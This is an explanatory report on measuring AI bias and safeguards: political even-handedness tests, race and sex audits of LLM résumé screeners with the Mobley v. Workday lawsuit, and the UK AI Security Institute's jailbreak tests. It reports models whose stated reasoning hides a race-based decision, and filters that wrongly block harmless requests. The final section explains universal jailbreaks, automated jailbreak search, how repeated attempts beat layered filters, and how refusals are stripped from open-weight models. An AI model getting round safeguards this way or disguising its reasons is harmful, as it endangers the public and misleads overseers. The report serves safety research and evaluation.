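The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced more, and liberal ones pulled the answers further from objectivity than conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so the grader evidently assigns some bias to almost any answer.

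OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include answers on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the same estimate would allow a rate of up to 1 percent among political responses, a hundred times higher but still low.

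A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and requests to evaluate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, looking for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness (percent) | Tested with its developer's system prompt |
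|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | No |
| Grok 4 | 96 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Yes |

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and a Claude model did the grading, although two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. The difference in system prompts, shown in the last column, is a better reason for caution about the ranking. Claude's system prompt included instructions on political balance, and Anthropic reports that such instructions can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. GPT-5 had no system prompt, so its score may not match what ChatGPT users would have seen.

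Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 percent of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time. Graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports from a manual check that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

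A high score for even-handedness does not mean that each answer is balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, but only 35 percent of its responses acknowledged opposing views. A model can treat both parties fairly by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each, but someone who asks for only one sees only one side. Whether that is a fault depends on the request, since a person who wants help with a debate speech may not need the other side's case.

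In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96. These are hardly improvements, since Anthropic had warned that results vary somewhat between runs. Several models now score so close to the maximum that the test can barely distinguish them. The test was also designed around US politics, and because it uses a single short prompt, it would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation. Anthropic has since begun a broader review with three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University.

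### A worked pair and false balance

Suppose a tester gives a model two prompts about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to more Americans. One asks for a short essay arguing that the law made American health care better, and the other asks for an essay arguing that it made health care worse. The model answers the first with three paragraphs on the fall in the number of people without insurance, and the second with four brief bullet points and a warning that the claim is controversial. A grader should mark this pair down because the model gave the second position an outline and a disclaimer instead of a full argument.

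A more even-handed model would also write three paragraphs for the critics, perhaps on the rise in premiums for people who bought their own insurance. It would add the warning to both essays or to neither. Both essays could be accurate, since coverage and premiums both rose. Whether health care got better depends partly on how much someone cares about each.

Now suppose the prompts ask for one essay arguing that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming and another arguing that it is not. A model could write two essays of the same length, with the same confident tone and evidence that looks equally strong. The pair would do well on the same criteria, but presenting the two positions as equally well supported is false balance. The scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports human activity as the main cause, so the opposing essay would have to leave out or distort most of what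 is known. A model that kept that essay short and noted that climate scientists reject its conclusion would be more truthful, but it could lose marks for doing so.

Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But the even-handedness score does not include a separate check of the facts. Testers could add one or leave out pairs on settled questions. Either way, someone has to decide which questions are settled. That is easy for the cause of global warming but much harder for the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment, on which economists disagree.

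The Energy Department's clause has the same problem. It forbids a model to disfavour any viewpoint by default, but also requires factual, grounded answers. No answer to the question of what causes global warming can fully satisfy both requirements. The sensible reading is that accuracy should take priority on questions of fact, but the clause does not rank the two.

### Where slant comes from

Slant can enter a model through its training text, the feedback that shapes its answers, or its developer's instructions. Some groups wrote more of the training text than others, and a base model learns to reproduce that mixture.

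Training with human feedback seems to change models' political slant further. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. Models trained with human feedback were closer than base models to the views of liberal and well-educated people. Similarly, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to follow instructions leaned more strongly towards the Democratic presidential candidate than their base versions did.

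These comparisons cannot show whether the slant came from the politics of the people who rated the answers, because the raters also worked from developers' guidelines and the training changed much else about the models. Another possible cause is training for accuracy. In *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models tended to become more left-leaning. The reason is unclear, and the result may not apply to finished chatbots. If ordinary training for accuracy did have the same effect, a developer who worked harder on truth-seeking could end up with a model that looked less neutral.

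Developers' instructions have the clearest effect, because a company can change them and compare the answers. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for matching written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic then repeats its instructions on political balance in the system prompt. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok before a run of antisemitic posts in July 2025. Disclosing the system prompt is therefore one of the more useful items on OMB's longer list, although the prompt will not reveal a slant the model learned from its training text.

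### Whether slanted answers change opinions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether a biased model can sway its users' political views in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Participants talked to a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias while they formed opinions on political topics or divided up a city budget. Those who used a biased model were more likely to adopt its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Most of the topics were unfamiliar, so participants may have had few firm views on them. The researchers also introduced the bias deliberately, so it was probably stronger than the slant in an ordinary commercial product.

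Potter, Lai and colleagues used ordinary models and did not tell them to persuade anyone. In their experiment, 935 registered US voters each had a short conversation about the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study measured stated preferences, and some participants may well have changed their minds again before they voted.

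The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, examined what people learn about politics from chatbots. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in the United Kingdom. About 13 percent of eligible voters, and 32 percent of those who used chatbots, had consulted one for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The researchers then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent.

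This is good news about misinformation, but a chatbot that teaches people only true things can still favour one party by choosing which ones to mention. Someone who learns that the number of uninsured Americans fell, but learns nothing about premiums, is better informed and may also have moved towards the Democrats.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with researchers from the same institute, tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who wanted to move public opinion would therefore have effective tools, but these results are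 weak evidence of how much an unintended slant changes anyone's views.

The experiments also leave out some of the uses that matter most to a government. If a model summarised thousands of public comments on a draft regulation and gave one side's objections less space, it could affect the decision without changing any official's political views.

### The dispute over a neutral baseline

Supporters of the rule can point out that government agencies serve people of every party and spend everyone's taxes. A person who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another, but cannot choose which model a federal agency uses to answer questions about benefits. The order also applies only to government purchases, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The ratings by Americans of both parties and the experiments on opinion suggest that the concern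 about political slant has some basis.

Critics reply that nobody can enforce neutrality without an agreed baseline. The baseline could be the midpoint between the two main parties, but that shifts whenever a party changes its platform. It could be average public opinion, but the public is sometimes wrong about facts. Expert opinion helps with facts but cannot settle how much a society should value equality or liberty. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* raises the same problem for military uses, asking what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

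A more serious charge is that the rule is itself slanted. The order describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no conservative equivalent. It also counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, although researchers can test some of the claims behind them. If a labour official asks a model to summarise the résumé experiments that found fewer call-backs for Black-sounding names, truth-seeking requires the model to report the result, even though people disagree about whether "systemic racism" is the right term for it. A cautious vendor might still prefer a model that avoids the subject.

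Trump's remarks at the time add to the suspicion that officials will look harder for one kind of slant. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's publication of its bias test in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* went further, arguing that the company was adapting Claude to political demands and citing a trait about respecting traditional values. The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic presents that trait as an example of those it has used since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. But it regularly revises its list of traits, and political pressure could have influenced its decision to publicise the work.

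Defenders can reasonably answer the charge of one-sidedness by pointing out that the later documents are more even-handed than the order. Vought restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and the Energy Department's clause protects every party and ideology. However, both documents are still based on the order, and an official who wanted to apply it selectively could quote its original wording.

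Some tests depend less than others on an agreed political baseline. A tester does not need to know where the political centre lies to see that a model wrote an essay for one party and a list of bullet points for the other. Paired prompts therefore work reasonably well on disputes about values, but poorly where the facts favour one side. Disclosure requires no agreed baseline, since anyone can read a system prompt and judge it by their own standards. This makes the case for requiring vendors to disclose their instructions and test results much stronger than the case for penalising them over a neutrality score.

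The remaining worry is how much discretion the rule gives officials. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she wants the government to evaluate models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks GSA's shorter clause leaves some room for this, but less than the drafts did. Publishing the government's test questions and scoring rules would let outsiders check whether the government treats mirrored requests alike. Developers could then train their models to pass, so agencies might publish some of the questions and keep the rest private, as the makers of factual benchmarks already do.

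## Unequal treatment by race and sex in hiring tests

Hiring tests have a clearer baseline than tests of political slant, where people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. If two résumés differ only in the applicant's name, a fair screener should treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report leaves out this kind of bias, but other researchers have audited dozens of models for it. A well-known 2024 study found that models mostly preferred White and male names. Later audits have mostly found either no difference or a preference for Black and female names.

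### Paired audits and the four-fifths guideline

The first résumé audits tested human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite an experiment published in 2004 in which fictitious applicants with distinctively White names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.

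In audits of language models, the model accepts, scores or ranks résumés in place of an employer, and researchers compare the results for each group.

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb under which they generally see evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose a screening tool selects 40 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below 0.8. The tool would have to select at least 32 percent of Black applicants to reach 0.8.

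The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail, depending on how high the selection rates are. Rates of 90 and 80 percent are also ten points apart, but their ratio is 0.89. The gap in the 2004 experiment was only 3.2 points, but the ratio was about 0.67 because few applicants of either race got a callback. The ratio can also be unreliable in small samples. If a tool selects 4 of 10 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is again 0.75, but accepting one more Black applicant would close the gap.

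A combined ratio can also hide problems in individual jobs. If a tool selects 50 percent of White and 30 percent of Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same number of applicants, the overall ratio is 1. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

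A paired audit checks whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, while the guideline concerns outcomes for real applicants, whose résumés differ. A tool that rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history would pass a paired audit of names but could still reject a disproportionate number of people who stopped work because of illness. US law calls this disparate impact, and it can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate.

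### The University of Washington study

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a document into a long list of numbers, rather than replying in text as a chatbot does, and documents with similar content get similar lists. Software can then pick the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of the job description.

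The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, selected the 10 percent of résumés closest to each job description, and checked whether one group appeared more often than chance would explain. Three models and nine occupations made 27 tests for race and 27 for sex.

White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the race tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Male names did better in 51.9 percent of the tests for sex and female names in 11.1 percent. White male names did better than Black male names in all 27 tests that compared them.

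These percentages are the share of tests in which one group had an advantage. The 85.1 percent figure does not mean that a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85 percent of the time, because even a small advantage would give the same figure if it appeared in as many tests.

The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to match the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent. The main test may be closer to what an employer would see, since real applicants' names are not matched for frequency. But it is weak evidence that the models reacted to race itself, because they may have favoured more common names.

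### Chat models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues tested 14 chat models on about 6,000 real job postings. They wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each posting, 24,024 pairs in all, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. In the other 94 percent of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. Overall, the model's acceptance rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants.

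None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The table shows five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
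| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap of all, favouring female names by 5.8 points. These reversals are still unequal treatment, and US employment law also protects White and male applicants.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps between groups when they made the hiring task more realistic. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 110 real résumés from information technology. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally.

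The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White applicants and female over male applicants. The gaps remained when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, which had seemed a likely cause.

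A gap of 12 percentage points in selection rates could give a ratio above or below the four-fifths threshold. Rates of 72 and 60 percent give a ratio of 0.83, while 42 and 30 percent give 0.71.

The newest models in these audits showed the least bias. Vohra and Ravikiran, who also measured how often models recognise a fairness test, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56 percent of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, a ratio of more than 0.99.

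### Why the audits disagree

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past equal treatment and then brought them closer to it. The OpenAI models fit this account, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 in the audit, and the researchers did not compare any model before and after the training they think caused these shifts. Model size may also matter, since the small Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points and the larger Llama 3.3 70B did not significantly favour either group.

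The models also did different tasks. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested measured how similar two documents were, while the chat models selected candidates to interview. Developers train chat models to avoid obvious discrimination, but they may not train embedding models to do so.

An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when scoring requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring and did not find it. Any penalty in their rankings was at most about 0.05 places in a list of four. However, they allowed ties and the earlier study did not, so being forced to put applicants in order may have caused some of the original effect.

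The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names in these rankings. Applicants listed first gained about 0.11 places. Always listing the White applicant first in an audit could therefore make a position effect look like racial bias.

Another possible mistake is to compare named résumés only with anonymous ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored a résumé lower when it had a name, while others scored it higher. One version of Gemini marked down an underqualified applicant under Black, Hispanic and White names alike. A researcher who had tested only the Black names would have seen the lower score and might have blamed race.

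Anti-bias instructions seemed to work in Karvonen and Marks's short prompts but failed once the prompts contained company details. Gao and colleagues named the company and gave no such instruction, yet they found much smaller gaps. The longer descriptions of company culture may explain the difference, or the résumés or models may, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

The practical lesson for employers is to test the exact prompt they plan to use. In Karvonen and Marks's study, asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the gap that details about Meta had caused, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

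### Editing the model and adding human review

Reading a model's stated reasons is a poor way to catch this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they altered the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

They had more success with editing the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. First they averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that tracks race inside the model. They then changed each internal state *v* to

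*v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the state lies along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves the state to that midpoint for every applicant, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. An employer can edit an open-weight model this way, but not a commercial model available only through the developer's service.

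The more common safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased recommendation. Their 528 participants came from a US online panel and were not professional recruiters, though many reported a little hiring experience.

Participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for a job. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were.

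For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendation chose a White majority 49 percent of the time. That rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only the two White candidates, and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-White candidates. With a more moderate bias, based on the behaviour of real embedding models, the figure was 75 percent when the AI favoured White candidates and 25 percent when it favoured non-White candidates.

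The 90 percent figure is the chance that two of the three people chosen were White, not the share of those chosen who were White. Participants chose about 95 percent of the qualified White candidates and 55 percent of the others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. Even the moderate bias gives a ratio of about 0.71, below the four-fifths mark.

In some conditions, participants who said the AI's recommendations were poor still followed them. The experiment made this easy because the four qualified candidates were about equally good, and participants lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. Recruiters who have more time and are accountable for bad hires might disagree with the AI more often. The results are good evidence that human review does not reliably remove bias, but weaker evidence of how much bias would remain in a real hiring department's decisions.

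### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring tools is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had reviewed the applications.

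In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday can be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a collective claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this. In June 2026 she allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

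None of these decisions establishes that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The law firm Duane Morris notes that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits. At that stage, a judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications. On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the great majority of those people. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.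 This weakens any inference from a rejection alone, but it does not show that the two sets of employers rejected people at the same rate. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

It is also unclear whether the case concerns language models. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. An embedding model could do all of this, but so could older software that matches keywords. The age claim covers applications since September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Mobley is therefore not a proven case of bias in a language model.

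The laboratory audits also cannot show what happened to Mobley. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have signalled his race. Karvonen and Marks found that the models they tested favoured applicants who listed such colleges, including Morehouse, but Workday's tools may behave differently.

Sellers reports that employers using Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period in dispute. This total is not enough to establish whether the software discriminates, because it combines rejections that followed an AI score with those a person made without one, and because most applications would fail even under a perfectly fair system. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications.

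An investigator trying to show that a tool wrongly rejected people would need to know which applications it scored and how employers used the scores. The investigator could then rerun the same applications with a different name or graduation date and see whether the scores changed. Comparing outcomes across groups of real applicants also requires data on their race, sex and age, and Workday says the data in the Mobley case do not include age. Employers and vendors hold most of these records. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) points out that few laws require audits of hiring tools. One exception is New York City, which has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

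## Harmful answers obtained by jailbreak: the UK government's safeguard tests

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards by asking for harmful help and seeing whether they get it. This is more direct than checking whether a hiring tool discriminates, which requires records that employers and vendors hold. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards this way with the cooperation of leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of its tests.

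### How a safeguard test works

The Institute's red team tries to make a model answer questions that its developer's policy requires it to refuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The testers look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests on the same model. Someone planning an attack would probably have many questions, so a jailbreak that worked for only one would be of little use.

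The main measure is how much time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must work reliably, and the answers it produces must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This excludes attacks that get past the safeguards but make the model write nonsense. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so recording only whether an attack succeeded would not distinguish one system from another.

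According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the testers share their findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The public report doesn't name the models in its safeguard results, so a buyer can't use those results to choose the best-protected product.

The Institute had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, but it did not use every method on each, so it may have tested the safeguards of fewer. Its results are a good reason to doubt any company that says it already has a model that resists all jailbreaks, though they don't prove that nobody can build one.

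### From 10 minutes to more than 7 hours

The report compares two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes "huge strides" but acknowledges that every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass.

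The two times measure somewhat different work. For the earlier model, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else spent discovering it. For the later model, the testers had to develop a new attack. If they had published it, the next person might also have needed only minutes, at least until the company fixed the problem. But the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

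Two models are also too few to establish a trend. The Institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured, and it considers biological misuse one of the most heavily defended areas.

The UK AI Security Institute's later results show that the strongest defences were still vulnerable in 2026. In February the Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the search for jailbreaks, expert hours are a less useful measure of an attacker's effort. Testers would also need to report how much computing the search used and how many attempts it took, since a company may notice thousands of failed attempts from one account. In May The New York Times reported that the Institute's testers had recently broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in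 about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

A jailbroken model may still give a useless answer. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Even if a jailbroken model is as accurate as a model without safeguards, both may be wrong. Finding out whether the answers help anyone do harm requires trials with people.

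### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers use examples to train models to refuse, which changes how a model responds but leaves in place much of what it learned in pre-training. The Institute's results are evidence of this, because jailbroken models answered about as accurately as models without safeguards, and they could not have done so if refusal training had erased what they knew.

The examples also cannot cover every request or every way of phrasing one, so the model has to generalise from those its developer included. It may answer a harmful request that looks unlike those it learned to refuse, or refuse a harmless one that looks too much like them. Nor can it learn from the text alone to separate requests that differ only in intent, such as one for a fake scam email to train staff and one for the same email to commit fraud.

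### Layered defences and false alarms

Refusal training is unreliable on its own, so companies have added other safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute links the improvement in its tests to better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Companies may also ban malicious users or pay outsiders who report ways around the safeguards.

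NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes the layers of safeguards around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Software monitors a model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the answer if the activity suggests harmful content is coming. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which flags material about biology or cybersecurity. A reasoning model then checks whether the flagged response breaks the rules. OpenAI can also act against individual accounts, and it reserves the most sensitive capabilities for defenders it has vetted.

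OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again. The amount of computing shows effort, but it is weak evidence of how secure the models became without knowing how many jailbreaks were found and how serious they were.

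Every layer can also block harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and mistakenly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the filter makes few mistakes per request, because harmless requests are so much more common.

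Adding a second filter with the same error rates can reduce either kind of mistake, depending on how the company combines them. The table is based on the assumption that the two filters make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Two filters, either of which can block | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
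| Two filters that must both agree | About 90 | About 25 |

OpenAI's fast classifier and slower reasoning model resemble the last arrangement, because the system blocks a response only if it fails both checks. The actual reduction in false alarms would almost certainly be smaller than in the table, because both filters may wrongly flag the same question, such as one about growing a virus for a vaccine. An attacker will also look for requests that both filters miss.

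A determined attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64 percent. A filter's average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it stops a persistent attacker. Banning the account after a few attempts can help even if the filter doesn't improve.

False alarms are also unlikely to fall evenly across users. In the example, a typical user would see one wrongful refusal in every 200 requests. A microbiologist might see many more, while someone asking for recipes might never see one. A company that reports only the overall rate could miss how unusable its product has become for a small profession.

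### Differences between companies and topics

Protection may vary by topic partly because blocking legitimate requests does more harm in some fields than in others. The UK AI Security Institute observes that misuse may be easier to block without hindering beneficial work when it has fewer legitimate counterparts. Cybersecurity is difficult because a company's security staff look for the same flaws in its software as a criminal would. OpenAI argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 will have safety benefits, since its tests suggest the models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in broad access, but refusing to help defenders does cause harm if it leaves flaws unrepaired.

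Protection can vary greatly between topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that advertises strong protection against biological misuse may therefore have done much less about fraud. Protection can also be uneven within a topic, and the Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

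The strength of safeguards also varies by company. In the Institute's latest tests before the report, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while other systems took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much each company invests in building and testing defences, and to which of its products get the strongest defences.

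The Institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in models' robustness to the attacks.

This supports the Institute's view that safeguards don't improve automatically as models do. It doesn't prove that company effort accounts for the other 90 percent, because the comparison did not measure effort. The competition also tested AI agents against attacks on many topics, so its success rates may not correspond to how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Greater capability may even make some systems easier to attack, if the model can understand a request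 that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

### Open-weight models

Most of these defences depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave those defences out. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can also remove the trained refusals cheaply. The developer can't fix a newly discovered jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded, or ban the people who run them.

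Davies describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but not every closed model is well protected. The Institute broke the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, but in about the same time as those of less well-defended ones.

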